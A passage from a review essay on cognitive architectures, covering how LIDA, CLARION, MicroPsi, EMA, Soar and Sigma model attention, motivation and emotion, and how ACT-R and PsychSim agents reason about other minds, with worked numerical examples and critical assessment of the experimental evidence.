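4. Broadcast: the winning coalition's contents go out to the whole system.
5. Action and learning: procedural memory contains possible actions, each with the context it suits, its expected result and a number for how reliably it produces that result. Actions that fit the broadcast, such as stopping or swerving, become candidates, and the agent selects one. Meanwhile, the perceptual, episodic and procedural memories all update themselves from the broadcast.

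Feelings affect several of these steps. Fear is an item in memory, like "truck", but it has a fixed negative value and an activation that varies with its intensity. It adds activation to the coalition it belongs to, which is how the truck beats the parcel, and to actions whose stored context includes fear. Franklin and Ramamurthy usefully describe emotions as a "common currency", since a truck and a low battery are otherwise hard to compare. Appraisal theories address how an agent decides which emotion fits an event.

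Franklin and colleagues explain that stronger feelings also produce stronger memories, but only up to a point, after which more arousal interferes with learning. LIDA learns from every broadcast and from nothing else, so attention determines what the agent will know later as well as what it does now. It adds new entries on very little evidence and lets them decay if they do not come up again. Franklin's group calls the broadcast content "conscious" only in this functional sense and takes no position on whether the agent experiences anything.

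Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, used brain recordings and stimulation experiments to estimate how long each phase of the cycle takes in people. Recognising a simple stimulus takes 80–100 milliseconds, the broadcast starts 200–280 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and choosing an action takes another 60–110 milliseconds, so a full cycle takes 260–390 milliseconds. Cycles can overlap as long as the broadcasts stay in sequence, so Franklin's group suspects that people complete five to ten a second. Planning and deliberation take many cycles.

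Some language agents also use a workspace, such as the system in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026), but *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) finds that such systems do not yet use results to learn which content to admit.

### Two simulations and a Navy job

Madl and his co-authors tested the timings with two software agents. The first watches a light and presses a button when it turns green. It took 283 milliseconds on average, compared with about 200 for adults, and they attribute most of the gap to anticipation, which the agent lacks. The result is weak evidence for the timings, because they had set the attention codelets to run every 200 milliseconds and action selection every 110 to match the human estimates, so the agent could hardly have reacted at a very different speed.

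The second simulation is more interesting. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport, a horizontal line jumped up a screen through 12 positions, over and over, and participants adjusted the speed until they saw all the lines at once with no movement. In one version the line covered half the screen's cycle and the screen then went blank for the other half. If consciousness came in strictly separate moments, there should be two speeds at which the movement disappears, one twice as fast as the other. People who started slow should stop at the first and people who started fast at the second. Allport found no such gap. LIDA's conscious moments are also discrete, but an important percept can carry over from one to the next, so Madl and colleagues expected their agent to behave as people do. These are the cycle times, in milliseconds, at which the movement disappeared:

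| Version | Starting speed | People (average) | LIDA agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half screen | Slow | 95.5 | 96 |
| Half screen | Fast | 81.4 | 96 |
| Full screen | Slow | 86.2 | 84 |
| Full screen | Fast | 70.7 | 84 |

The agent passes the main test because, like the participants, it shows no twofold gap. It also produces the same result from both directions, whereas people stopped about 15 milliseconds lower when they started fast. Madl and colleagues treat that difference as insignificant, and the human data are noisy. Passing the test removes an objection to discrete conscious moments, but other theories could pass it too.

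LIDA's predecessor, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), was built to do the work of US Navy detailers, the roughly 280 people employed to find each sailor a new post at the end of a tour of duty. Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* describes how IDA did this for aircraft technicians. It read a sailor's email, looked up the personnel record, searched the list of open jobs and negotiated by email until the sailor accepted an offer. If they could not agree, IDA assigned the sailor a job anyway.

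IDA scored each candidate job with a weighted sum of measures such as moving costs and fit with the Navy's roughly sixty policies. It then built a timeline for the better jobs, covering leave, travel and any training, and calculated how many months outside the job's window the sailor would arrive. IDA chose among the remaining jobs in the global workspace. A codelet that gave most weight to moving costs, for example, might propose the cheapest job. If no other codelet objected or made a rival proposal before the time set by a timekeeper ran out, IDA offered that job. To stop two codelets from repeating rival proposals forever, each repeated proposal had less activation than the last, and the timekeeper allowed less and less time.

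By Franklin's account, IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. But it never dealt with sailors actually looking for a post. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy changed its plans and asked for a system in which each of its more than 300,000 sailors would have an agent, so IDA was tested by detailers playing sailors. Franklin (2003) reports in *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* that the detailers typically nodded as they watched it work and said, "Yes, that's how I do it."

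IDA therefore shows that an agent with a global workspace can do a complicated office job, but not whether the workspace helped. Franklin reports no comparison with a version that simply offered the highest-scoring job, and much of IDA's competence came from policies and scoring functions that people had written for it. TacAir-Soar has the same problem with hand-written knowledge. We also learn little about feelings from IDA, because in 2003 the mechanism for involving emotions in its decisions had not yet been coded.

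### CLARION: skills, rules and drives

CLARION, developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his group, starts from the observation that people can often do things they cannot explain, such as keeping their balance on a bicycle. It therefore stores knowledge at two levels. The implicit level consists of neural networks in which no single unit stands for anything a person could name. The explicit level consists of rules and concepts that the agent can inspect and state. Both levels can hold knowledge about the same thing, and both contribute to decisions.

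This pairing runs through all four of CLARION's subsystems:

- The action-centred subsystem controls what the agent does, with networks for skills and rules for deliberate procedures.
- The non-action-centred subsystem holds general knowledge and memories of events, as associations in networks and as explicit associative rules.
- The motivational subsystem has drives at the implicit level and goals at the explicit level.
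- The metacognitive subsystem monitors the others, sets goals and adjusts settings such as how fast they learn.

CLARION and LIDA thus separate the conscious from the unconscious differently. In CLARION, explicit knowledge is the kind that is open to awareness, whereas in LIDA any content can become conscious if its coalition wins the competition for attention.

In ACT-R's usual account, skills begin as facts and become procedures, and Soar's chunking compresses reasoning that was already explicit. CLARION can also learn a skill first and then derive explicit rules from it. Its networks learn by trial and error, using a method much like Soar's reinforcement learning. When an action turns out well, the agent forms a rule linking the situation to the action, then revises the rule as evidence comes in.

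Sun's group has studied how CLARION learns rules in a task where the player steers through a simulated minefield. Suppose the agent turns left when there are mines ahead, clear water on the left and plenty of fuel, and this works. It records the action and those exact conditions as a rule, then considers whether the fuel matters. CLARION estimates a rule's success rate by adding 1 to its successes and 2 to its trials, so that a lucky start does not count for too much. If the rule has succeeded 6 times out of 8, its estimate is 7/10, or 0.70. If turning left under the other two conditions has succeeded 12 times out of 14 across all fuel levels, the broader rule's estimate is 13/16, or about 0.81. This is higher, so the agent drops the fuel condition, as long as the original rule already did better than turning left regardless of the situation. If a rule starts to fail, the agent narrows it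 again, and eventually deletes it if narrowing does not help.

This addresses part of Laird's complaint that Soar cannot bootstrap itself. A CLARION agent can acquire explicit knowledge that nobody gave it and that it did not reason its way to. However, its rules can mention only features the designer has supplied, so an agent whose sensors do not distinguish mines from rocks will not extract a rule about mines.

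CLARION's drives include needs such as food, water and avoiding unpleasant things, and social ones such as belonging, achievement, power and fairness. An agent can also acquire new drives through conditioning or instruction. Sun computes the strength of a drive as

strength = gain × deficit × stimulus + baseline

The deficit is how much the agent lacks something, the stimulus is how much opportunity the situation offers to get it, and the gain and baseline are constants that can differ between individuals. Because the deficit is multiplied by the stimulus, a hungry agent with no food in sight is not overwhelmed by hunger and can do other things.

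Drives influence actions indirectly, through the scores of possible goals. A goal's score is the sum of the drive strengths, each weighted by how much the goal would serve that drive. Suppose an agent has a deficit of 0.8 and a stimulus of 0.5 for food, and a deficit of 0.4 and a stimulus of 0.9 for company. With a gain of 1 and no baseline, its drive strengths are 0.40 for food (0.8 × 0.5) and 0.36 for company (0.4 × 0.9). Eating alone has a weight of 1 for food and 0.1 for company, so it scores about 0.44. Dinner with a friend has weights of 0.7 and 0.8, so it scores about 0.57. The agent will probably choose the dinner, even though hunger is its stronger drive. It will sometimes eat alone because the choice is partly random.

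Of the three architectures, CLARION is supported by the widest range of human data. Sun's group has simulated tasks that people learn without being able to say what they have learned, such as pressing keys in response to lights that follow a hidden sequence. It has also simulated explicit puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Another simulation uses the motivational part of the design to explain why people perform worse under pressure, by having anxiety shift the balance between the implicit and explicit levels. But a model that can adjust this balance has a good deal of freedom to fit results, and most of the tasks are small laboratory ones, so the simulations support CLARION more as psychology than as a route to AGI.

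### MicroPsi: emotion as a way of thinking

Bach's MicroPsi implements and extends the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Its agents have physiological needs, such as energy and freedom from damage, and social needs, such as acceptance by others. The lecture slides *MicroPsi* (Bach, 2015) also list two cognitive urges, competency and uncertainty reduction. These two are the most relevant to general intelligence, because an agent that wants to be less uncertain will explore when it has nothing else to do, and one that wants to be competent will practise.

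Each need works like a leaky tank with a target level, and the urge to refill it grows as the level falls. Events that raise the level act as rewards, and events that lower it act as punishments. The designer supplies the needs, but the agent learns its goals from these rewards and punishments by discovering which places, objects and actions satisfy each need.

The agent also has modulators, settings that change how it thinks without changing what it knows. Arousal governs how ready it is to act, resolution level governs how much detail it takes in when it perceives and plans, and the selection threshold governs how hard it is for another motive to displace the current one. In Dörner's theory, emotions are configurations of these settings. An angry agent has high arousal, low resolution and a high selection threshold, so it acts fast, ignores detail and persists with its current motive. A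 sad agent also has a high selection threshold, but its arousal is low and its resolution is high, so it broods. MicroPsi therefore treats an emotion as a change in how the agent processes information, whereas LIDA treats fear as one more item to process.

An example with invented numbers shows how a falling need changes attention first and then action. A robot is exploring a building to reduce its uncertainty. That urge is 0.5 and the robot estimates an 80% chance of success, so the motive has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Because it is the current motive, the selection threshold of 0.10 is added, bringing it to 0.50. The robot's battery is fairly full, so its energy urge is 0.3. It knows where to recharge and estimates a 90% chance of success, so the energy motive has a strength of only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

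As the battery runs down, the energy urge rises and activates memories of whatever has satisfied it before. While still exploring, the robot begins to notice charging posts that it would previously have driven past. When the urge passes about 0.56, the energy motive exceeds 0.50 and takes over, and the robot heads for a post. The strong urge also raises its arousal, so it plans a rough route quickly. Its selection threshold rises too, so an unfamiliar object on the way is less likely to distract it.

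The threshold matters again at the charging post. Without it, the robot would switch motives whenever the energy urge crossed about 0.44, so it would leave after a few seconds of charging, use a little power and turn back. With a threshold of 0.10, now attached to the energy motive, it keeps charging until the urge falls below about 0.33.

Dörner's group compared Psi agents with people in a computer game where the player explores an island in a vehicle that needs supplies and can be damaged. The game suits the theory better than a reaction-time task because the player has to balance several needs over a long time. Its results are also harder to interpret, since different mechanisms could produce similar journeys. MicroPsi agents have mostly run in simulated worlds. Bach and others have since extended the model to conversational agents and to tracking people's emotions.

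### More design than testing

The usual objection to these architectures is that their designers have specified far more than they have tested, and LIDA is the clearest case. In a 2016 tutorial, Franklin and colleagues counted some seventy-five published papers on it. The University of Memphis' *IDA and LIDA* page lists four human experiments that LIDA agents have replicated, all on timing or attention. A couple of years before the tutorial, LIDA's whole treatment of emotion and most of its learning existed only as a conceptual design. Some of this has changed. By 2018 a simulated infant vervet monkey was learning the meaning of alarm calls, and McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) described a motivational system that ranges from instant alarms to deliberate planning. The newest entries in the University of Memphis' *Papers* list, from 2023, cover models of the self and agents that describe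 their own conscious contents.

Franklin's group defends fitting LIDA's many settings to a few experiments as a first step towards Newell's goal of one set of values that holds across experiments. Madl and colleagues accept that their results do not prove the cognitive cycle or its timings, but add that if no such set of values exists, the settings that cannot be tuned will show which modules are wrong. This is a sound test, but four experiments are too few to carry it out.

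Another reply is that breadth has to come first. Researchers cannot use a model of memory alone to study how fear changes what a person remembers, and Franklin and colleagues present LIDA partly as a source of hypotheses and an aid to thinking about how the pieces fit together. Psychologists have good reason to accept this argument, but it is less useful to someone building an AGI, who needs to know whether a part makes the agent more capable.

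Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, credit MicroPsi and CLARION with modelling motivation, which few architectures do, but object that MicroPsi's needs are all hard-wired. They would prefer motivations to develop from the agent's body. Bach can reply that the agent's goals are not fixed, since it learns what satisfies its needs. People also seem to be born with hunger and a liking for company. But the designer still chooses the needs, and MicroPsi's tests so far have not shown that this list is the right one.

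Some of these mechanisms would be easy to test. For example, removing the selection threshold from the robot above would make it dither. The claim that matters for AGI is that an agent with needs for competence, certainty and company becomes more generally able than one without them. Testing it would require running two agents, identical apart from their needs, for a long time in an environment rich enough for the difference to show. The human-data simulations and the Navy work did not make this comparison.

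## Emotion as appraisal, and reasoning about other minds

A LIDA agent gives fear a weight in the competition for attention, but something must first determine that a reversing truck calls for fear and a careless driver for anger. Appraisal theories, developed by psychologists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer, try to explain that step. They claim that emotions arise when people evaluate an event against their own goals, judging whether they want it, how likely it is, who caused it and what they can do about it. A cancelled meeting can therefore please one person and worry another.

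Several architecture builders have concluded from this that emotion and social understanding come largely from general mechanisms. An agent that plans already has to judge whether events help its goals, what will probably happen next and whose action caused what. If emotions are patterns in those judgements, they need little machinery of their own. Understanding other people might need little more, since an agent that can plan for itself could run its planning again with somebody else's beliefs and goals in place of its own. Gratch and Marsella (2004) also claim that appraisal informs thinking in ways that traditional models of intelligence often ignore.

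### EMA: quick evaluation of a slowly changing picture

The most detailed version of this position is EMA, short for "Emotion and Adaptation", which runs on Soar. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) separate inference from appraisal. Inference covers perceiving, remembering and planning, and can be slow. It builds a "causal interpretation" in working memory, which represents past events, the present situation and possible future actions. Each state in the interpretation has a probability and a utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. Appraisal automatically derives a few general features from everything in the interpretation at once. People can startle in a fraction of a second and brood for days. Marsella and Gratch think one kind of appraisal covers both, and that the speeds differ because the interpretation sometimes changes quickly and sometimes slowly.

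EMA records these values for each relevant item in the picture:

- Relevance: whether it bears on anybody's goals, directly or through its consequences.
- Perspective: whose viewpoint the agent is taking.
- Desirability: how good or bad it is from that viewpoint.
- Likelihood: how probable it is.
- Expectedness: whether the agent could have predicted it.
- Causal attribution: who deserves the credit or blame.
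- Controllability: whether the person whose viewpoint it is could change it.
- Changeability: whether somebody or something else could change it.

Patterns of these values correspond to emotions:

| Pattern | Emotion |
| --- | --- |
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Desirable, not yet certain | Hope |
| Desirable, certain | Joy |
| Undesirable, not yet certain | Fear |
| Undesirable, certain | Sadness |
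| Undesirable, somebody else's doing, at least partly controllable | Anger |
| Undesirable for somebody else, one's own doing | Guilt |

One event can fit several rows. An unexpected present, for example, brings both surprise and joy. The pattern determines what the agent does next, and the labels are mostly a convenience for tasks such as choosing a facial expression.

### One event in numbers

In EMA, the intensity of hope is the utility of a wanted outcome times its probability, and the intensity of fear is that utility times the probability of not getting it. Joy and sadness appear only once the outcome is certain.

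Suppose a woman has applied for a job that she values at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that missing it would be as bad as getting it would be good. Her emotions change with her chances:

| Moment | Chance of an offer | Hope | Fear | Joy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She applies | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The interview goes well | 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| She hears of a strong rival | 25% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
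| The offer arrives | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A rejection would have produced sadness of 0.80 instead.

Hope and fear are tied when she applies, so which one she dwells on depends on her mood. EMA calculates mood by summing the current emotions of each type and mapping each total to a value between 0 and 1, which it then adds to every emotion of that type. If other troubles have left her mood at 0.3 for fear and 0.1 for hope, the fear about the job counts as 0.70 and the hope as 0.50, and she responds to the fear.

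EMA then selects a coping strategy, which acts on whatever produced the appraisal. If the woman has some control, she makes a plan, looks for information or asks somebody for help. If she has none, she may instead change what she believes or how much she cares. After she hears of the rival, wishful thinking might raise her estimate from 25% to 40%, which cuts her fear from 0.60 to 0.48. Distancing, or caring less, might lower the value she places on the job from 0.8 to 0.5, which cuts her fear to about 0.38. Neither strategy changes her actual chance of getting the job. EMA's other strategies include shifting the blame, finding a silver lining, procrastinating and giving up.

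A psychologist's model of people needs to include these strategies because people use them. A designer of a general agent would want planning and the search for information, and might well want the agent to drop hopeless goals, but has an obvious reason to leave out wishful thinking.

### A pigeon and two games

Marsella and Gratch illustrate EMA with an accident. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one of the actors looked surprised and then frightened, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and moved to help it.

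In the EMA simulation, an unexplained sound produces surprise, and the agent turns to look. It sees a bird approaching and infers that the bird may attack. Injury is undesirable and uncertain, and the agent cannot easily prevent it because the bird is too close to hit. The agent feels fear and backs away. About 300 milliseconds later, it has room to swing an umbrella. The bird is as threatening as before, but the agent now has some control, so fear turns into anger. Then the bird gets caught in another actor's hair. The probability of an attack drops to zero, and the agent turns to helping the bird.

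The simulation goes wrong at the end, producing anger although the actor seemed concerned for the bird. Guilt was the only emotion in EMA that depended on harm to somebody else, and Marsella and Gratch suggest adding more. They acknowledge that they chose the possible states and actions themselves and set the timings from the video. The episode therefore shows that EMA can represent a rapid sequence of emotions, but it does not rule out other explanations. Scherer's theory can account for the same 2.6 seconds. It holds that people check an event's relevance, its implications, their power to cope and its fit with social norms, always in that order.

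The intensity formulas are easier to test. *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, 2009) analysed 101 people who played the board game Battleship with up to $10 at stake. Each player's opponent secretly worked for the experimenters, watched the board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses. Players rated their emotions at the start, middle and end of the game.

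Multiplying utility by probability accounted for 93% of the variation in hope and 92% in fear. Adding the two, as some rival models do, accounted for 60% and 30%. Multiplying accounted for less of the variation in joy and sadness, at 80% and 83%. Sadness grew with roughly the cube of the chance of losing, so an even chance of losing produced about an eighth of the sadness of a certain loss. This pattern falls between a steady increase and EMA's sudden jump at certainty.

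These percentages make the model look somewhat better than it is. They describe averages for four groups of players rather than individuals, each formula had several adjustable constants, and EMA's creators ran the comparison. Still, the rival formulas had the same advantages and did worse.

In 2015, Gratch, Cheng and Marsella tested a bolder prediction in *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*. If only appraisal matters, two situations that people appraise alike should produce the same emotions, however different they look. The experimenters had 49 people play Battleship and 78 play a computer game in which rapid clicking helps move a mouse icon towards a goal. They rigged both games so that every player took a lead and then fell back to even. EMA predicts that hope and joy will rise with the lead and then return to their starting levels, and in both games they did.

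The players' own estimates complicate this result. In the mouse game, the average estimated chance of winning fell from 67% to 61% between the start and the return to even, while the average importance of winning rose from 63 to 69 out of 100. Multiplying the two gives about 42 both times, and hope hardly moved, as EMA would predict. In Battleship, the product rose from about 37 to 42, but reported hope fell by almost 6 points. With 49 players, that fall could be due to random variation, and multiplying averages is a rough method, so the Battleship result is weak evidence either way.

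### What an agent gains from emotion

EMA explains how thinking leads to emotion, but an AGI designer also needs to know what emotion would contribute. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) argue that an agent already has to compute appraisals to control its behavior. They start from Newell's breakdown of quick reactions into perceiving something, attending to it, comprehending it, deciding on a response and carrying it out. An agent needs to know what is sudden or relevant to its goal to decide what to attend to. It comprehends an event by comparing it with a prediction, and it makes the next prediction when it chooses an action. Appraisal theories list these same quantities, so on this account an emotional reaction is a by-product of ordinary control.

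Their example is a person who presses a button to turn off a light. The Soar model calculates the strength of the emotion in two parts. One is an average of appraisals such as suddenness and relevance to the goal. The other is a surprise factor:

surprise = (1 − P)(1 − D) + P × D

Here P is the probability the agent assigned to the predicted outcome, and D is how far the actual outcome differed from it. Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the light will go off. If it does, D is 0 and surprise is 0.1. If the light stays on, D is 1 and surprise is 0.9. Other things being equal, the agent reacts nine times as strongly when the light stays on.

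This formula conflicts with EMA's, because hope in EMA is strongest when success is nearly certain, whereas in the Soar model an expected event produces little emotion. In the 2009 Battleship study, a simplified formula based on changes in expectation did worse than predicting the average every time. Such formulas do well in experiments where a single gamble is won or lost immediately, but in a long game it is unclear which earlier moment to measure the change from. Perhaps EMA's formula describes how people feel about their prospects, and the Soar model's describes how they react to news.

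In Marinier's (2008) thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, the Soar model also uses emotion as an internal reward for reinforcement learning. Pleasant states give positive rewards and unpleasant states give negative ones, in proportion to their intensity. Mood, which follows recent emotions more slowly, provides reward between them.

Marinier and Laird compared three Soar agents learning a route through a maze. The first received a reward only when it reached the goal. The second received rewards from its emotions along the way, and the third from its emotions and mood together. The agents with emotional rewards learned faster, and adding mood helped further.

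The likely reason is that the emotional agents received feedback more often. An agent that gets its first reward at the exit has to find the exit by chance before it can learn anything. But one of the appraisals, conduciveness, depends on whether an event is on the path to the goal, so the emotional agents also had information that the first agent's reward did not contain. The experiment shows that appraisals make a useful reward signal, but not that they work better than a plain measure of progress, because no agent in the comparison received one. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* describes the benefit for machine learning as a possible gain in learning efficiency, and adds that emotions can also communicate an agent's state to people.

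Rosenbloom's architecture, Sigma, uses appraisals to save effort. It represents knowledge as probabilities in a network whose parts exchange numerical messages. In 2015, Rosenbloom, Gratch and Volkan Ustun described how it calculates two appraisals automatically. Surprise measures how much an observation changes the system's expectations. Sigma multiplies the old and new probabilities of each possibility and takes the square root, then sums the results, subtracts the total from 1 and takes the square root again. Surprise is about 0.26 if an observation shifts the odds from 90:10 to 60:40, and about 0.02 if it shifts them only to 92:8. Desirability measures how closely the current situation matches the goal.

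Sigma combines surprise and desirability to direct its attention. It processes surprising or desirable things in detail and passes simplified messages about everything else. Surprise and desirability thus affect how every part of the system works, much as modulators do in MicroPsi, but Sigma derives them from its ordinary calculations.

### Two proposals for the Common Model

The Common Model of Cognition, the shared specification drawn from Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, has no component for emotion. Researchers held a workshop on the gap in June 2022, and four of them, including Rosenbloom, Laird and Lebiere, then developed its ideas further. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, divide emotion into three aspects. A nervous speaker can illustrate them:

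- Cold: reasoning about emotion, such as realising "I'm nervous because I haven't prepared". The existing parts of the Common Model already do this.
- Hot: the body's contribution, such as a racing heart. This stays outside the model but feeds into it.
- Warm: the fixed processing in between, which produces an emotional state and lets it alter memory, perception and choice.

The proposal adds two modules for the warm aspect. A metacognitive assessment module monitors the other modules and produces simple appraisals such as surprise and familiarity. An emotion module combines these with signals from the body, perception and working memory. It outputs a short list of numbers, perhaps only how pleasant the state is and how aroused the agent is. These numbers enter working memory, where the agent can reason about them, and also affect the other modules directly, for example by changing which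 memories the agent recalls.

Rosenbloom and his co-authors don't specify how the modules work inside, but they point to precedents. One is a proposal to add an emotional term to activation in ACT-R. Recall time in ACT-R falls exponentially as activation rises, so an emotional bonus of 0.5 (an invented figure) would multiply recall time by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. A frightening memory would take almost 40% less time to recall than an otherwise identical neutral one.

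Attendees at the workshop's last session seemed to agree on a simpler version. Rosenbloom and colleagues did not treat that as settled, because only part of the community had attended and the version had been worked out in a few days. They emailed the attendees twice about the fuller design, the second time with a questionnaire, but even the attendees did not reach a consensus, so emotion remains a proposal. Conway-Smith and West (2023) had already called the question unresolved in *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, and listed five quite different ways researchers had modelled feelings or emotions.

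The proposal partly abandons the idea that general mechanisms are enough. Ordinary reasoning still handles judgements such as who is to blame, but several leading designers of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma now think the architecture probably needs dedicated parts to produce emotional states and spread their influence.

Most of the same researchers took the opposite approach to metacognition, for which CLARION has a separate subsystem. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, add no new modules, because they think reasoning about oneself differs from other reasoning only in its subject. They ask instead for three extensions to what working memory can hold or receive:

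- Reports on how each module is doing, such as a failed recall or a feeling that the answer is there somewhere.
- Memories of past situations from an episodic memory, so the agent can review what it did.
- Hypothetical situations, which the agent can reason about with its normal knowledge but marks as unreal.

In one example, a robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator opens and closes the door for every item, and its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls the episode and notices that it closes the door only to open it again at once. It then imagines having just stored one item with more still to go, and suppresses the closing action in that imagined situation. Its normal learning mechanism turns the result into a rule.

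In another example, an agent playing the word game Wordle recalls "tripe". According to its memory reports, the word is uncommon but feels very familiar, so the agent concludes that it was probably an earlier answer and discards it.

Soar and Sigma create hypothetical situations in their substates. ACT-R has no built-in equivalent, so its modellers reserve places in memory items to represent them. The same ability matters for understanding other people, because the agent must reason about another person's view of the world, too, without mistaking it for its own.

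### Putting oneself in an opponent's place

Laird lists theory of mind among the abilities of Soar agents. In *It Knows What You're Going To Do* (2001), he described an early example, a Soar bot that played the shooting game Quake II. The bot had knowledge about choosing weapons, collecting supplies and moving between rooms. Laird enabled it to predict its opponent's actions by applying that knowledge to the opponent's situation.

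To predict its opponent's behavior, the bot represents in a substate what the opponent can probably see, including guesses about the opponent's health and weapon. It then selects the action it would take in that position. If that action is to fetch a better weapon from another room, the bot simulates the opponent setting off and repeats the process for the next step. If it finds that it can reach a room on the route first, it goes there and sets an ambush. Chunking then turns the prediction into a rule.

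This is efficient, since a bot that learns a new tactic can immediately foresee it in others. But the bot assumes its opponents play as it does, so it will confidently make wrong predictions against a beginner who wanders at random or an expert who uses tactics it lacks.

### A false belief, step by step

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which someone has to predict the behaviour of a person who is mistaken. Ann moving Ben's keys while he is out is an example. A simplified ACT-R model could handle it like this:

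1. Ben hangs his keys on a hook and goes out. The agent stores a memory item for the event, including the fact that Ben saw it.
2. Ann moves the keys to a drawer. The agent stores this too, with only Ann as a witness.
3. Somebody asks where Ben will look. The simplest strategy is to recall where the keys are. If the agent stored the hook event 100 seconds ago and the drawer event 10 seconds ago, their basic activations are about −2.30 and −1.15. The drawer comes to mind first, and the agent gives the wrong answer, as most three-year-olds do.
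4. A better strategy checks whether Ben saw the event. He did not, so the agent rejects it and searches for an earlier one that he did see. It recalls the hook.
5. The agent records "the keys are on the hook" as Ben's belief, separately from its own.
6. It applies a rule that it would use for itself: to get something, go where you believe it is. It predicts that Ben will go to the hook.

Only the fourth and fifth steps are specific to other minds, and they use the same memory and rules as everything else. This supports the claim that theory of mind consists of general mechanisms and some learned strategies.

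Burcu Arslan, Niels Taatgen and Rineke Verbrugge tested that claim on children in 2017 with a harder kind of question. In a version using the keys, Ben secretly watches through the window as Ann moves them to the drawer. A flatmate later moves them to a coat pocket, and neither Ann nor Ben notices. The child is asked where Ann thinks Ben will look. The right answer is the hook, because Ann believes Ben saw nothing. A child who ignores beliefs will say the pocket, and one who considers Ben's belief but not Ann's will say the drawer.

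Arslan and colleagues built two ACT-R models of how children choose between such strategies. One learned from reward by adjusting the utility of its rules. The other stored its strategies as memory items and recalled the most active one. Only the second predicted that children who fail would mostly stop one step short and give the drawer as their answer. In an experiment with 72 children aged five and six, 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% stopped one step short and 29% ignored beliefs. This is better evidence than most of the field offers, because two models built on the same architecture made different predictions and the children's errors fit one better. It supports an account of how children select a strategy but does not explain how they acquired strategies about beliefs.

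### Robots with models of their teammates

The US Naval Research Laboratory put ideas of this kind on robots using ACT-R/E, a version of ACT-R with a body. Laura Hiatt, Anthony Harrison and Greg Trafton (2011) gave a robot a way to handle a human teammate who does something unexpected. The robot runs several hypothetical models of the person, each with different beliefs or a different path from the same beliefs to an action, and looks for the one that best explains what happened. If a teammate walks to the wrong room, for example, the robot might conclude that she missed a change of plan and tell her about it. People judged this robot more natural and more intelligent than either one that said nothing or one that only pointed out the discrepancy.

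That experiment measured people's impressions, which can mislead, as an earlier project of Trafton's shows. The project began with a girl of three and a half who played a credible game of hide-and-seek although she did not seem able to take another person's perspective. Trafton and his colleagues proposed that she had learned what makes an object a good hiding place, such as being able to get under or inside it. They built an ACT-R model based on this idea, and a robot running it hid much as she did. Someone watching the robot could have credited it with a theory of mind that its program did not contain.

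### Agents with different goals

In David Pynadath and Marsella's PsychSim, each agent has its own goals, its own beliefs about the world and simplified models of the other agents, so it need not assume that they think as it does. These models may in turn contain models of further agents. The agent picks the action with the best expected result, given how it expects the others to respond.

Pynadath and Marsella illustrated reasoning about other minds in 2005 with school bullying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bully values his classmates' laughter at 6 and being punished at −10. If he thinks there is a 30% chance of punishment, tormenting his victim is worth 6 − 3 = 3, and he does it. If a threat from the teacher raised his estimate to 80%, the value would fall to 6 − 8 = −2, and he would stop. But whether he believes the threat depends on his model of the teacher. If he thinks she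 dislikes confrontation and would gain little from following through, he discounts the threat.

Mei Si, Marsella and Pynadath later added appraisal to such agents, based on the beliefs and predictions the agents already used to make decisions. Because each agent models the others, it can work out whether another agent caused a harm and could have acted differently. Social emotions such as anger and guilt depend on these judgements, so they need a theory of mind.

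Pynadath, Rosenbloom and Marsella (2014) used Sigma to explore how an agent could learn about the other party in an abstract negotiation task. They compared four approaches, in which the agent had no model of its partner, assumed that the partner followed a fixed pattern, chose between possible goals supplied in advance, or inferred the partner's goals from its behaviour. Sigma's single learning mechanism handled all four, which shows that one general process can support several kinds of social learning, although the task had very few possible moves.

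### Where these models stop

In each of these systems, a modeller had already worked out much of the social situation. The false-belief agent receives a short list of events with the witnesses marked, whereas a real observer must notice that Ben has left, judge whether he could have heard the drawer, and realise that his beliefs matter. EMA can appraise an event from another agent's viewpoint, but it has no general way to recognise what others intend. A rule written for that scene produced the inference that the pigeon might attack. Marsella and Gratch also assume that the agent can observe everything about the present, so it is never itself mistaken about where the keys are.

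Conversation is the largest gap in these models. USC researchers created virtual people for training using larger systems that combined EMA with perception, planning and language processing. These characters worked within scenarios for which designers had listed the relevant goals, actions and events. In PsychSim, a teacher can threaten a bully, but the threat is one of a fixed set of messages rather than a sentence that the bully has to interpret. If a friend says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, an agent would have to combine tone, history and common knowledge to guess what she believes and wants, and none of the general mechanisms described here can supply that knowledge.

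## NARS and OpenCog Hyperon: general intelligence not copied from people

Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and EMA all rely on people as the main evidence about how a mind can work. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI", think general intelligence has principles that are not specific to humans. They see human psychology as one example of those principles, shaped by a particular brain and history, and see no special reason for engineers to copy it.

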